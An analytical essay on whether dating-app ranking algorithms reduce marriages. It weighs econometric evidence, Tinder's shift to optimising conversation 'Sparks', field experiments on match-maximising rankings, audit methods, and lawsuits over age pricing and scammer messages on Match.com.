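If apps were keeping people single on a large scale, marriage statistics might show it. Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026), in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, looked for such effects in US counties. They studied dating websites from 2002 to 2013 and phone apps from 2017 to 2023, excluding 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. They used browsing and phone records shared by panels of people to measure how often residents of each county used online dating, then compared this with the number of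 marriages and divorces in the county the following year.

Simply comparing counties could mislead, because a county with many single people will have a lot of online dating and perhaps few marriages, even if the apps have no effect. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use dating apps but affects marriage and divorce in no other way. Their instrument was the amount of online dating in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. When more people join an app in one county, it becomes more useful to people in the next, because apps show profiles from a wide area. The researchers then checked whether marriages and divorces change with only the part of a county's online dating that use in these nearby counties can predict.

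| Effect of a 1% rise in online dating | Marriages in the next year | Divorces in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, 2002–2013 | No significant change | +0.50% |
| Phone apps, 2017–2023 | −0.40% | −0.33% |

In an average county, the increase for websites is slightly less than one extra divorce a year. Divorces may have fallen in the app period simply because fewer people had married.

In the website period, use by people under 35 raised marriages, while the increase in divorces came mainly from people over 35. In the app period, use of apps aimed at LGBTQ+ people raised marriages very slightly, but other apps reduced them. Apps for people seeking a serious relationship reduced marriages (0.18%) about as much as casual ones did (0.16%). The researchers sorted apps into these two types mainly by asking ChatGPT how each was marketed.

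I would treat the estimates with caution. By one standard test, the instrument predicts local use only weakly. The test gave values between 2.2 and 3.1 for the main marriage and divorce results, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10. Ershov and colleagues acknowledge this and report two checks that offer some reassurance. They found no effect when they replaced the neighbouring counties with randomly chosen ones, and more distant neighbours gave results in the same direction. But neighbouring counties also share housing markets, employers and changes in attitudes. If marriage became less popular across a whole region while dating apps spread there, this method could make the decline in marriage look like an effect of the apps.

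Even if the estimates are right, they don't show what the platforms intended. Ershov and colleagues explain them with a model in which no company tries to delay anyone. Easier search and more choice make users choosier, much as faster search does in the model by Antler and colleagues, so each encounter is less likely to lead to a relationship. Profiles on phone apps also contain less information than those on the older websites, so good partners are harder to spot. These effects don't depend on a profit motive, and an app run by a charity could also reduce marriages through them.

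Companies' motive to keep customers also doesn't explain the change between the two periods well on its own. Match.com charged monthly subscriptions in the website period, so companies had a reason to keep customers then too, but marriages didn't fall. Something else must have changed, such as the technology, the people who used it or what they wanted from it.

Fewer marriages may not mean fewer happy couples, because some people live together without marrying and others avoid a bad marriage by waiting. Ershov and colleagues review mixed evidence on the quality of relationships that began online. One study found that marriages between people who met online were less likely to end in divorce, another found them less satisfying than other marriages, and a third found no difference in quality.

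Population studies estimate the effect of using dating apps more rather than less, so a rise in marriages wouldn't have ruled out that companies hold back good matches. Testing for that would require comparing the ranking a company uses with another it could have used, on the same users, and counting how many left with a partner under each.

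## What dating companies have told their algorithms to maximise

Most dating companies don't disclose what their ranking algorithms maximise. Tinder is a partial exception, because Match Group has spent the past two years explaining to investors why it was changing the app. Over about ten years, Tinder moved from scoring people by popularity, to balancing several targets that included revenue, to predicting which pairs will have a conversation.

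### Popularity, likes, retention and revenue

In 2016, Fast Company reported that Tinder gave every user a hidden desirability score, which staff called an Elo score after the chess rating system. A like from a popular person raised a user's score more than a like from an unpopular one, much as a chess player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. By most accounts, the app then tended to show people others with similar scores, a rough version of assortative matching. The score gave Tinder the information Gieselmann's platform would need to arrange introductions that fail, but nobody has shown that the company used it that way. In 2019, Tinder said it no longer relied on the score and prioritised people who were active at the same time.

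DatingNews (2026) reports that until July 2026, Tinder ran separate recommendation systems whose objectives included likes, retention and revenue. Critics were right to suspect that the company had built revenue into its algorithms, but that doesn't mean the algorithms prolonged anyone's search. A revenue term could favour profiles that tempt people to buy a super like, and some of those purchases may have led to relationships. Tinder hasn't published the weights, so outsiders can't tell how often the revenue term changed which profiles users saw.

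Spencer Rascoff became Match Group's chief executive in February 2025, a year after users sued the company over the design of its apps. Umoh (2026), in *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating*, reports that when Rascoff asked Tinder's employees what success looked like, he got blank stares, and that those who did answer often named the quarterly profit targets the company had promised Wall Street. Even designers and engineers judged their work by financial goals. This is Rascoff's own account, and as the new chief executive he had some reason to make the previous leadership look bad. But it fits the possibility that nobody at Tinder planned to keep users single and the app drifted towards whatever earned money.

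### The move to Sparks

Rascoff introduced Sparks as a goal for the whole company. According to Umoh, Tinder had analysed millions of messages, and the results suggested that conversations with at least six exchanges were more likely to turn into flirting and plans to meet.

In Match Group's *MTCH Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Rascoff also told investors that more Sparks should improve retention and word of mouth, which would bring in more users. Tinder therefore uses Sparks as a proxy for a connection between two people, and its managers also treat them as an early sign of growth.

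In July 2026, Tinder merged its separate systems into one, in an update called "Queue Unification v2" on a company slide. The merged system ranks profiles by the chance that two users will match and then reach a Spark. At an investor event on September 3, Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said that "the only objective that our machine learning algorithms optimize on is sparks", according to DatingNews.

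That statement covers the algorithms, but other things also affect whom a user sees. Users can still buy a boost to promote their profiles. Managers also choose which new versions of the app to keep, and Match Group (2026), in its results for 2025, lists measures of profit and cash flow among the figures that determine managers' pay. A company can remove revenue from an algorithm's objective and still reject a change to that algorithm because it would cost too much.

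### How a new objective changes the order

Suppose that Tinder can show Mia three men, and that the old system scored each of them with a weighted sum:

old score = chance of a like + 5 × rise in her chance of returning tomorrow + 2 × expected revenue

The first two quantities are in percentage points and the last is in cents. The weights and the figures below are invented.

| Candidate | Chance that Mia likes him | Rise in her chance of returning | Expected revenue | Old score |
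|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 60% | 2 points | 5 cents | 80 |
| Leo | 50% | 1 point | 2 cents | 59 |
| Sam | 30% | 1 point | 1 cent | 37 |

Tom is popular, so Mia will probably like him and might pay for a super like to get his attention. The new system still considers her chance of liking him, but not his popularity or the chance that she will pay. It also considers what is likely to happen afterwards.

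| Candidate | Mia likes him | He likes her back | A match reaches a Spark | Chance of a match | Chance of a Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 60% | 5% | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Leo | 50% | 40% | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Sam | 30% | 40% | 25% | 12% | 3.0% |

The old score ranks Tom first and Sam last. Ranking by the chance of a match would put Leo first, although he seldom writes to his matches. Ranking by the chance of a Spark puts Sam first and Tom last.

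Removing the revenue term would change the old scores to 70, 55 and 35 but leave the order the same, with Tom first. Ranking by likes alone would also give that order, so a charity that ran a dating app and maximized likes would make the same mistake. Revenue could change the order in other cases, though. If showing Leo earned the company 15 cents instead of 2, his old score would rise to 85 and he would overtake Tom solely because of the extra revenue. Someone who saw only the lists from before and after the change couldn't tell whether the old order came from greed or from a crude measure of interest.

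### What happened to Tinder's figures

The table compares Tinder's figures with those of a year earlier. The last column follows from the two Spark columns. If the number of users who reach a Spark falls by 1% while the share who do so rises by 6%, the total number of users must have fallen by about 7%. For both months of March, the calculated fall matches the fall in monthly users that Match Group reported.

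| Period | Users who reached a Spark | Share of users who reached one | Daily users | Total users (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | −11% | −1% | −9% | −10% |
| March 2026 | −1% | +6% | −6% | −7% |
| April–June 2026 | −4% | +2% | −4% | −6% |
| July 2026 | −1% | +5% | −2.5% | −6% |
| August 2026 | +2% | +6% | −1% | −4% |

The share of Tinder users who reached a Spark was growing just as fast in March, four months before the merger, as it was in August. Compared with March, the whole improvement in the number of Sparks came from a slower loss of users. DatingNews presents the rise from July to August as a sign that the new system is working, but the dip in the second quarter makes the July change look more successful than it would beside the March figures. The improvements to recommendations and Tinder's new social features may still be "having the intended effect", as Rascoff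 said.

The share can also rise without anyone having a better time. Suppose 20 of an app's 100 users reach a Spark and the company then removes 10 users who never talk to anyone. The share rises from 20% to 22%, although the same 20 people are having the same conversations. Tinder has been removing accounts that people don't use for dating, which may explain some of the increase.

Umoh reports that matches rose 14% from the previous year. The number of users who reached a Spark rose far less, so either the extra matches seldom led to long conversations or they went mostly to people who would have had one anyway.

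Paying users and revenue have improved less than Sparks. Tinder had 8.6 million payers in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.5 million in the second, both 5% fewer than a year earlier. Revenue rose by 2% in the first quarter, but would have fallen by 3% without favourable exchange rates. In the second quarter, it fell by 1% to about $457 million.

Match Group's total revenue was 1.2% lower than a year earlier in the second quarter, according to StockStory's *MTCH Q2 Deep Dive* (2026), and 2.5% lower in the third, at $891.2 million, according to FinancialContent. These totals are a poor guide to the effect of Tinder's new objective because they also include losses from Azar, another Match Group app. Apple removed Azar from its app store for six weeks in early 2026, and the version that returned earns less. Match Group expected this to cost about $20 million in the second quarter and to hold revenue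 down for the rest of the year. Azar alone could account for most of the third-quarter fall of about $23 million.

### Why these figures can't isolate the algorithm

Tinder changed many other things in the same period. Mathur (2026), in *Tinder unveils biggest product overhaul in years at Sparks 2026 keynote*, counts more than ten new features announced that March. About one in five users aged 18 to 22 now use Double Date, which lets friends look for dates in pairs. The company also added facial verification, fixed crashes, improved its emails and changed its advertising. Its own slide marks several updates to recommendations between January 2025 and July 2026, and the July merger hadn't reached every group of users by September 3. The August figures therefore include both users who had the new system and users who didn't.

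Year-on-year comparisons also look better when the previous year was bad. The number of users who reached a Spark fell by 11% in the year to March 2025 and by another 1% in the year to March 2026, leaving it about 12% below its March 2024 level. Rascoff rightly called the smaller decline a meaningful improvement.

A more convincing test would run the old and new systems in similar places during the same weeks. Tinder has run something closer to this in Australia, where it tries out product changes in a programme called Project Aurora. A whole country suits such a test because Australians mostly match with each other and so seldom meet users on the old version.

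Match Group reported that Tinder's monthly users in Australia were down 12% from a year earlier in January 2025 and down 9% in December. It called the signs encouraging and said the changes it tested there had cost less revenue than it expected. But Tinder's worldwide figure also improved by three points, from −10% in March 2025 to −7% in March 2026. The periods don't match exactly, and other countries may have had some of the features first tested in Australia by early 2026, but the published numbers don't show that Australia improved more than Tinder did worldwide.

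### What a loss of revenue would mean

Rascoff warned investors in late 2025 that changes meant to improve users' results could reduce revenue in the short term, as StockStory's *Match Group’s Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reports. The company expected tests of changes to the user experience to cost Tinder $14 million in the fourth quarter of that year, according to Quartr's *Match Group (MTCH) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). It put the cost at about $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and allowed for $10 million in the second. It set aside $45 million, about 5% of Tinder's revenue, for the second half of the year, although the chief financial officer said that recent quarters hadn't required the full budget.

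Such a loss would show that the old version of the app earned money in ways that the new one doesn't, but not that the old version kept people single. In the example with three candidates, no one has found a partner, but moving Sam above Tom still costs the company 4 cents each time Mia looks at the top profile, because she is less likely to buy a super like.

The timing of a fall in revenue could help separate lost sales of this kind from success exits. If revenue fell within days of a change, people were probably buying fewer extras. A loss from success exits would build up over months, as new couples cancelled their subscriptions. Match Group does not publish data that would show either pattern.

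Steady revenue after the change wouldn't show that the old objective was harmless either, because an app could lose some subscribers to relationships and keep an equal number who would otherwise have given up.

One of Match Group's results suggests the opposite. Rascoff told investors in May 2026 that changes to recommendations had raised women's Sparks by 6% and the number of women using Tinder each day by 2%. Men then had more women to talk to, and their Sparks rose by 5% and their daily numbers by 1%. Together with other changes that the company had feared would cost money, this raised revenue by $15 million a year, because men spent more when more women stayed.

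That is less than 1% of Tinder's revenue, but it counts against the view that Tinder was skilfully profiting from poor matches. If the old ranking had already maximised revenue, no change to it could have raised revenue further. The company had apparently overlooked an improvement that helped both its users and its income. Tinder resembled the invented App A, where so many people leave discouraged that better matching pays for itself. The result doesn't show what would happen once Tinder had made every such improvement. Companies also tend to choose favourable results to share with investors.

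### From six exchanges to a relationship

A Spark is a better objective than a like because it requires interest from both people and some effort. Maximising Sparks also lowers the rank of people like Leo, who collect matches and never write. Still, Tinder's evidence for the six-exchange threshold comes from the messages, where the company can see two people making plans to meet but not whether either turned up. It hasn't published how often a Spark leads to a date.

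Counting Sparks misses some successes. If two users swap phone numbers after four messages and meet the next day, they never reach a Spark. The count also includes many conversations by people who enjoy chatting but don't intend to meet anyone.

Suppose Ben has a 4% chance of reaching a Spark with Mia, and 2% of his Sparks lead to a date. Sam has a 3% chance, and 20% of his Sparks lead to a date. Tinder's objective would rank Ben first, although Mia would be more than seven times as likely to go on a date if she saw Sam (0.6% against 0.08%). People like Ben may have been too rare to matter before Tinder began to maximize Sparks. But an algorithm that searches for whoever is most likely to keep a conversation going will find them and show them to more people, which weakens the link between Sparks and dates that justified the objective.

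New features can have a similar effect. Tinder reported that women who swipe on profiles in its Astrology Mode are more likely to reach a Spark than women who swipe on ordinary profiles. This may be because star signs are easy to chat about. Otani's study of birthdays on IBJ showed that a rise at an early stage can go with a fall at a later one. Tinder measures nothing beyond the conversation, so it can't rule this out.

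### Hinge asks whether people met

Hinge, which belongs to the same company, does try to measure whether matches lead to dates. Since 2018, it has used a feature called We Met to ask people who exchanged phone numbers whether they went on a date and whether they would like to see the other person again. Hinge uses the answers to improve its recommendations. They are much more relevant to its claim to be "designed to be deleted" than whether two people exchanged six messages.

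The answers are incomplete because people can ignore the question, and a couple who hit it off may delete the app before answering. A good first date also may not lead to a lasting relationship. But Hinge's example shows that an ordinary subscription app can collect reports of dates without IBJ's contracts and counsellors, so the difficulty of measuring dates doesn't fully explain why Tinder stops at conversations.

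Also in 2018, Hinge began to suggest one especially promising person to each user, using ideas from the Gale–Shapley algorithm. This method, which economists also call deferred acceptance, pairs people so that no two would both prefer each other to their own partners. Suppose Mia and Ana both prefer Tom to Sam, and Tom prefers Ana to Mia. Both women first propose to Tom. He keeps Ana's offer and turns Mia down, so she proposes to Sam, who accepts. Mia would rather have Tom, but he wouldn't leave Ana for her, so the result is stable.

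The method guards against congestion instead of maximizing a number as Tinder's does. But its pairings are only as good as the preferences it is given, and a dating app has to infer most of those from likes, so a pairing can be stable according to people's swipes and still be a poor one.

Sekiya and colleagues tested deferred acceptance in simulations based on CoupLink's data, recommending each woman to at most 25 men. Deferred acceptance spread attention more evenly than ranking women by the chance of a match, but it produced 14% fewer matches. When they discounted matches with women who had too many, the two methods performed almost equally. With a looser limit of 40 men, deferred acceptance did about 5% better. On this platform, the choice of limit therefore mattered more than the use of deferred acceptance.

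In March 2025, Hinge introduced a new recommendation system that uses more AI, and Match Group later told investors that the system had raised matches and exchanges of contact details by about 15%. Exchanging contact details is closer to a date than a Spark is, since people usually do it because they plan to meet or at least keep talking.

Hinge's revenue grew by 26% year over year in the last quarter of 2025 and by 28% in the first quarter of 2026, when the number of payers rose by 15% to 2 million and average spending per payer rose by 11%. Match Group presents this as evidence that good results for users lead to growth, and describes the Hinge team's objective as "helping users get out on great dates".

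The growth fits that account, but much of it came from new countries. Hinge had recently opened in Mexico and Brazil, and its monthly users in the European countries it was expanding into rose by nearly 50% in 2025. In English-speaking countries, where people have known the app for years, the number of monthly users had stopped growing, but revenue rose by 17%. Good recommendations might persuade more people to pay, but so might new prices or tighter limits on the free version.

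Dating companies can also sell features meant to help users. In early 2026, Hinge was testing Signals, a badge for people who complete their profiles and reply to messages. Rascoff told investors that features like this create "new surface areas to potentially monetize later". If Hinge ever sold such a badge, Mia could no longer use it to see which men make an effort.

### An American app that wanted matches but favoured likes

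Field experiments give much firmer evidence than company results about the effects of changing a ranking. Rios, Saban and Zheng worked with a large American dating app, which they agreed not to name, for *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization* (2022). The app had about 800,000 active users and showed each of them three to nine profiles a day, usually three.

The company told the researchers that its primary objective was to maximise matches, but they found that its algorithm tended to favour likes. They designed a replacement that predicted individual taste more accurately and accounted for whether the other person would return the like and for differences in how often people log in.

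The researchers also accounted for how recent matches affect users' behaviour. Users with more recent matches liked fewer new profiles, but other factors could have influenced this pattern. For example, someone who had a wonderful date with a person they met elsewhere might become choosier, give fewer likes and get fewer matches. To separate these effects, the researchers used a change the company made on May 17, 2019. Until then, users saw people who had already liked them only if those people had logged in within the past 45 days. Dropping this rule suddenly gave some users extra matches with people who had stopped using the app. The researchers compared these users with others who had been liked by similar people but didn't see them. Each extra match reduced the chance of liking another profile by at least 3%.

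The rule change also shows what can go wrong when a company counts matches. It raised the total by introducing users to people who had probably left, which the users couldn't know at first. An objective based on conversations would have given those introductions almost no value.

In August 2020, the company ran the new algorithm in Houston for a week and kept the old one in Austin and Dallas. It compared whole cities because users affect each other. If only half the people in Houston had received the new recommendations, their likes would have gone to people in the other half and made the comparison less accurate.

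| City | Matches in the week before | Matches during the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (new algorithm) | 704 | 890 | +186 |
| Austin | 901 | 836 | −65 |
| Dallas | 1,113 | 1,168 | +55 |

Matches in the other two cities fell by 5 on average, so the researchers credit the new algorithm with 191 extra matches, a gain of 27%. A second test in Austin also showed a gain of at least 27%. Likes in Houston fell by 9% over the same period, so a manager who judged the algorithm by likes would have concluded that it made the app worse.

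The test lasted only a week, and most of the new matches came from showing people someone who had already liked them, so the algorithm could have been using up a stock of old likes that would soon run out. Rios and colleagues checked this and found that 49% of the matches during the test came from likes given that same week, up from 38% the week before. This makes it less likely that the gain would vanish, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be after a year.

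The company let the researchers see its algorithm, tested theirs and then worked with them to extend it to other cities. A firm that was deliberately holding back matches is unlikely to have done this. The company's old algorithm seems to have fallen short because nobody had built a better one. However, firms that work with academics may not be typical, and the study doesn't report whether revenue changed or whether more people went on dates.

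Even here, the objective determined only part of what people saw. Every list of profiles first had to satisfy a set of "business constraints", most of which the researchers couldn't disclose. One they could describe was that nobody should see the same profile twice. The new algorithm freely chose only 38% of the profiles it showed in Houston. We can't tell from Kuruvila's statement how much of what Tinder's users see depends on its objective, because a company can give its algorithm a single objective and still decide most of the list by other rules.

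### CoupLink accepts fewer matches to spread them out

CoupLink was maximizing something close to the expected number of matches, with a few adjustments to relieve congestion, when Sekiya and colleagues began studying it. Before running a live experiment on the platform, they used its data to simulate several objectives for about 8,000 men and 5,000 women in the region around Tokyo.

| What the ranking maximizes | Likes per woman per day | Matches per man per day | Women with at least one match | Men with at least one match |
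|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 5.4 | 0.040 | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Matches | 3.7 | 0.123 | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Matches, with a cap for each woman | 3.7 | 0.093 | 9.3% | 4.0% |

Maximising matches instead of likes gave about three times as many matches from 31% fewer likes. This agrees with the result in Houston, and neither change involved charging users differently.

The cap is a more debatable choice. It stopped the system from recommending a woman to more men once her expected matches for the day reached 1.5. Total matches fell by a quarter, and slightly more women got at least one match, but fewer men did. CoupLink was willing to try this because it considers a user's chance of getting at least one match one of its most important measures. The company thinks a first match greatly improves satisfaction and retention, much as Kishimoto and colleagues found on another Japanese platform. Tinder's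 measure of the share of users who reach a Spark follows the same reasoning, since a second Spark for the same person doesn't raise it.

The company ran the capped ranking for two weeks in January 2026. Before the test, the most crowded 0.1% of women's daily records, which distorted the overall results, accounted for 4.6% of all recommendations. These women returned likes unusually often, which the old objective rewarded, but like Leo's matches, theirs on CoupLink seldom led to messages, only about a third as often as other women's. The cap limited the attention they received even though the system did not have to detect that they rarely wrote to anyone. An objective based on conversations would have lowered their ranking directly.

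For everyone else, the extra matches had no measurable effect on how many messages people sent. Two weeks may have been too short for a difference to appear, or the extra matches may have been ones that neither person cared enough about to start a conversation.

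## What audits, regulators and court cases have shown

Most evidence about ranking algorithms comes from dating companies or from researchers who worked with their records. Outsiders have also investigated these companies through audits, regulators' inquiries and lawsuits. In an audit, someone other than the platform examines how it treats its users.

These investigations have produced evidence of very different strength. An allegation is one side's account before a court has tested it. A settlement ends a dispute in exchange for money or promises, normally without an admission of wrongdoing, so it mainly shows what a company would give to avoid a trial. A finding is a decision by a court or regulator that somebody broke the law. A measurement comes from counting or comparing, and its reliability depends on the method.

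Critics of dating apps also tend to conflate misleading sales, paid access to likely partners, and degraded recommendations. An app makes a misleading sale if it tells Mia that a man likes her, she subscribes to read his message, and he turns out to be a scammer whom the company already suspected. It sells access to a likely partner if it works out that Sam would suit her and charges her $4 to contact him. It degrades her recommendations if it moves Sam down her list so that she keeps searching and paying. Only degraded recommendations would confirm that an app keeps people single for profit, and they are the hardest to detect from outside.

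### What an outsider can see

One way to audit an app is to create test profiles that differ in a single respect, such as age, and record whom the app shows to each. On a dating app, however, real users also see the test profiles, and their likes can affect whom the app shows the test accounts next. Two accounts that start out identical may soon get different recommendations because a few strangers happened to like one of them. The audit also wastes the time of users who like the fake profiles.

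*App Time* (2026) used research personas on Tinder and analyzed the data passing between the app and the company's servers. The app feels immediate to users, but it keeps checking with the servers in the background. The study shows that outsiders can learn a good deal about how an app works technically, although it examined timing rather than whom Tinder recommends.

Auditors can also collect information from real users. Courtois and Timmermans (2018), in *Cracking the Tinder Code*, tried experience sampling, a method in which researchers repeatedly contact volunteers and ask what is happening to them at the time. They aimed to form hypotheses about how Tinder's algorithm might behave, based on the company's technology and business interests, and then see whether users' reports could test them. Such reports can show whether, for example, people who swipe more get more matches. But several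 different rankings could produce the same pattern, and so could other differences between people who swipe a lot and those who don't.

European law gives people a right to the data that a company holds about them. The French journalist Judith Duportail used this right in 2017 and received about 800 pages from Tinder. Such a file mostly records what the user did on the app, so it is a poor guide to the people the app considered but didn't show them.

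According to *Note 13—Commitments and Contingencies* in Match Group's 2025 annual report, the Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February 2020 into how Tinder handles requests for data and how long it keeps users' information. In January 2024, the regulator sent the company a preliminary draft decision, which alleges, but does not yet find, that some of these practices break European data protection law. Match Group believes it has strong defences and estimates that the case could cost it anything from a nominal amount to $60 million.

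A more basic problem with all of these methods is that an outsider can't see whom the app left out. Suppose 1,000 men in Mia's city fit her settings, and the app shows her 100 of them. Two of those 100 are suitable, meaning that each would like Mia and she would like him, so she gets two matches. The table gives three invented situations that would all lead to this result.

| How the app ranks | Suitable men among the 1,000 | Suitable men in a random 100 | Suitable men Mia saw |
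|---|---|---|---|
| Very well | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| No better than chance | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| It holds suitable men back | 60 | 6 | 2 |

Mia's own records would be the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, an auditor would have to know how many suitable men the app passed over, and nobody can be sure that two people would like each other until each has seen the other's profile. Only the company could find out, by showing users a random sample of the people it would normally leave out and counting the matches.

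Even a simple comparison of match rates would need a large sample. On the South Korean app that Celdir and colleagues studied, only about one recommendation in 530 led to a match. Detecting a 25% gap, like the one between their match-maximizing and income-maximizing rankings, would take about 280 matches from the worse ranking, or roughly 150,000 recommendations under each. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. At two recommendations per person a day, an auditor would have to follow about 200 people for a year under each ranking. The real number would be higher because some users get far more matches than others.

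Gieselmann's model predicts that desirable users see other desirable users less often than they would by chance. Volunteers could partly test this. If several hundred people in one city recorded every profile they saw, an auditor could check whether the popular volunteers saw fewer popular people than the others did. Even if they did, there would be an innocent explanation. Many apps give priority to people who have already liked the user, and a popular user has been liked by many people, most of whom are less popular than she is.

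Abel, Pei and colleagues, in *Tinder Will Know You Are A 6*, interviewed 22 Tinder users and found that they had different theories, held with varying confidence, about whether and how the app used algorithms, and changed their behaviour accordingly. The interviews are good evidence of what users believe, but not of what Tinder does. Myles and Blais (2021), in *Top 5 Tinder Hacks! Blackboxing Algorithms in the Dating App Industry*, argue that the industry can use the mystery around its algorithms for commercial ends. A user who thinks a hidden score is holding him back may well buy a boost to get round it.

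None of this outside research measures whether an app holds back good matches, so it can't show whether Tinder does.

### Age and the price of Tinder

Prices are much easier to audit because testers can compare the prices they see. In 2020 the Australian consumer group Choice had 60 people look up the price of Tinder Plus and found prices ranging from A$6.99 to A$34.37 a month. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation and Consumers International published a similar test covering six countries, in which Tinder charged people aged 30 to 49 about 65% more on average than people aged 18 to 29.

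These tests show convincingly that people paid different prices for the same thing. They are less convincing about why, because the samples were small and the testers differed in sex, location and other ways as well as age. Clearer evidence about age came from a lawsuit in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tinder $60.5 Million Age Bias Class Action Deal Gets Early Nod* (2026), Tinder began in March 2015 to charge Californians more for its premium services if they were above an age limit of 29 or 30.

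Allan Candelore sued that May, arguing that the policy broke a state civil rights law. The case took more than ten years. Match Group reports that in July 2024 the court allowed Candelore to represent about 270,000 subscribers, and that Tinder agreed in September 2025 to pay $60.5 million. The court gave the settlement final approval in June 2026, and the lawyers' share was more than $20.1 million (Mealey's, 2026, *$60M Settlement Of Tinder Age Bias Class Claims Gets Final Approval*). That leaves an average of about $150 for each subscriber, before other costs.

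Tinder settled the age discrimination lawsuit and denied any wrongdoing. It had already stopped charging by age in all its markets in 2022, according to TechSpot's *Tinder settles age discrimination lawsuit for $60 million*. Tinder's use of age pricing is well established, but the question of whether it was legal under California law never went to trial.

Charging older people more is a separate matter from the three complaints about sales, access and recommendations, because a company could do it while stating the price honestly and giving everyone equally good introductions. In Gieselmann's model, a platform that can charge each person what a partner is worth to them has no reason to arrange introductions that fail, so a law requiring one price for everybody may make the company depend more on long searches. But age is a very rough guide to what someone would pay for a partner, so ending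 age pricing probably made little difference to how Tinder ranks people.

### Messages from suspected scammers

The best-documented complaint about misleading sales came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It sued Match Group in September 2019 over Match.com, the company's older subscription website. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) lists five practices, two of which concern messages from people the company suspected of fraud.

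Match.com let anyone create a profile for free, but only subscribers could read messages. When someone wrote to a woman who hadn't subscribed, the site emailed her an advertisement. In one example, Match.com told her that she had caught a man's eye and asked, "Could he be the one?", but she had to subscribe to find out who he was.

Match.com also screened its members for likely scammers. When it flagged an account, it withheld that person's emails from subscribers until it had finished a review. The FTC alleged that it let those emails through to nonsubscribers, along with the advertisement. A nonsubscriber who then paid to subscribe might find a scammer's message waiting. If the review had finished by then, the new subscriber would learn only that the sender's profile was "unavailable".

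| What the FTC alleged | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each day's new members who were using the site for scams | As much as 25% to 30% | 2013 to mid-2018 |
| Subscriptions bought within 24 hours of an advertisement for a fraudulent message | 499,691 | June 2016 to May 2018 |
| Messages that reached non-subscribers but that the site would have held back from subscribers | About 4 million, to 2.25 million people | June 2016 to early May 2018 |
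| Recipients of these messages who subscribed within 24 hours | More than 250,000 | June 2016 to early May 2018 |
| Accounts with held-back messages that the company later confirmed as fraudulent | About 87.8% | June 2016 to early May 2018 |

The count of 499,691 subscriptions came from the company's own analysis. The FTC alleged that the company regularly tracked how many subscribers these messages brought in. If so, it knew that suspected scammers increased sales.

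The figures don't show how many sales the suspicious messages caused. About 11% of the 2.25 million recipients subscribed within a day, but some of them had probably just joined and were going to pay anyway, and others would have received genuine messages too. If 8% would have subscribed without the suspicious messages, those messages caused about 70,000 of the roughly 250,000 sales. A comparison with people who had received only genuine messages would have shown the actual effect.

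Match (2019) rejected the whole case, accusing the FTC of misrepresenting internal emails and relying on "cherry-picked data". It said that most of the flagged accounts belonged to spammers, bots and people promoting a business, not romance scammers. It also said that it caught 85% of improper accounts within four hours and 96% within a day, and that fraud had made up 1% or less of emails on the site since 2013.

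Both sides' figures could be right. Scammers might be a quarter of a day's new members and still send very few of the site's emails, if the company removes most of them within hours. But quick removal doesn't resolve the complaint about the advertisements, because these went out with the messages and a user could subscribe in response before the review had finished. The company might also have argued that non-subscribers needed less protection because they couldn't read the messages, but the advertisements were meant to get them to subscribe, and then they could.

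In March 2022, Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed both claims about these messages. According to the text of his order on PacerMonitor, he held that the company had immunity under Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users write. He did not decide whether the allegations were true, because at that stage a judge assumes they are and asks whether the law would allow the claim.

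The FTC had argued that it was challenging the company's own advertisements, but Judge Kinkeade disagreed. Goldman, a law professor, quotes his reasoning in *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*: the harmful material was the scammer's message, while the advertisement was an automatic notice that any message would have triggered. Kinkeade also pointed out that the FTC had not accused the company of creating fake accounts or of advertising only the fraudulent messages. Goldman called the ruling a "surprisingly bad loss" for the agency.

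The same reasoning could protect a ranking algorithm. Kinkeade treated recommendations, like email notifications, as neutral tools for passing on what users had written. An American company might raise the same defence if a subscriber sued it for showing her the wrong people, although another court could rule differently.

The ruling also removed most of the money at stake. It barred the FTC from recovering $844 million in losses, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine For Defrauding Customers*. The agency pursued the remaining claims and sought up to about $257 million in damages and penalties. In August 2025, after both sides had prepared for trial, the company agreed to pay $14 million, about a day and a half of its revenue.

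According to the FTC, the settlement covers three practices. Match.com promised six free months to subscribers who didn't "meet someone special" in their first six, without making the conditions clear. It locked people out of their accounts after they disputed a charge and lost, and it made subscriptions hard to cancel. The company must now state the terms of any guarantee, not penalize people for disputing charges, and provide a simple way to cancel. It told reporters that it "admits no liability", according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025).

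To qualify for the free months, a subscriber had to contact or reply to at least five different members every month and keep a public profile with a photograph. A subscriber who gave up halfway through, perhaps because the site had nobody suitable for them, would have lost the guarantee.

Match had replied that 84% of subscribers who began cancelling online finished within 24 hours, and that another 4% finished later. By those figures, about one in eight people who started to cancel never did. Some will have changed their minds, but a company that profits from retention has little reason to find out how many could not work out how to finish.

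The part of this case about scammers' messages remains an allegation, though a detailed one that rests partly on the company's own numbers. The settlement concerns other practices and contains no admission, so the case does not prove that dating apps use fake interest to sell subscriptions, although people often cite it as proof. Truth in Advertising's *Match Group* lists a similar class action against OkCupid, which alleges that the site enticed people to pay to connect with users who had supposedly liked them.

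Australia's consumer regulator sued eHarmony, a dating site that Match Group doesn't own, in 2023 over how it had described its free membership, prices and automatic renewals. The Federal Court ruled against the company, whereas the American cases produced no findings. The ruling makes misleading sales the best established of the three complaints, but it concerns what customers learned before they paid and doesn't address how eHarmony matched them afterwards.

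### Paying to reach the most promising people

Dating companies openly advertise that they sell access to likely partners, as Hinge does with its roses. The legal dispute is over whether customers understand this before they subscribe.

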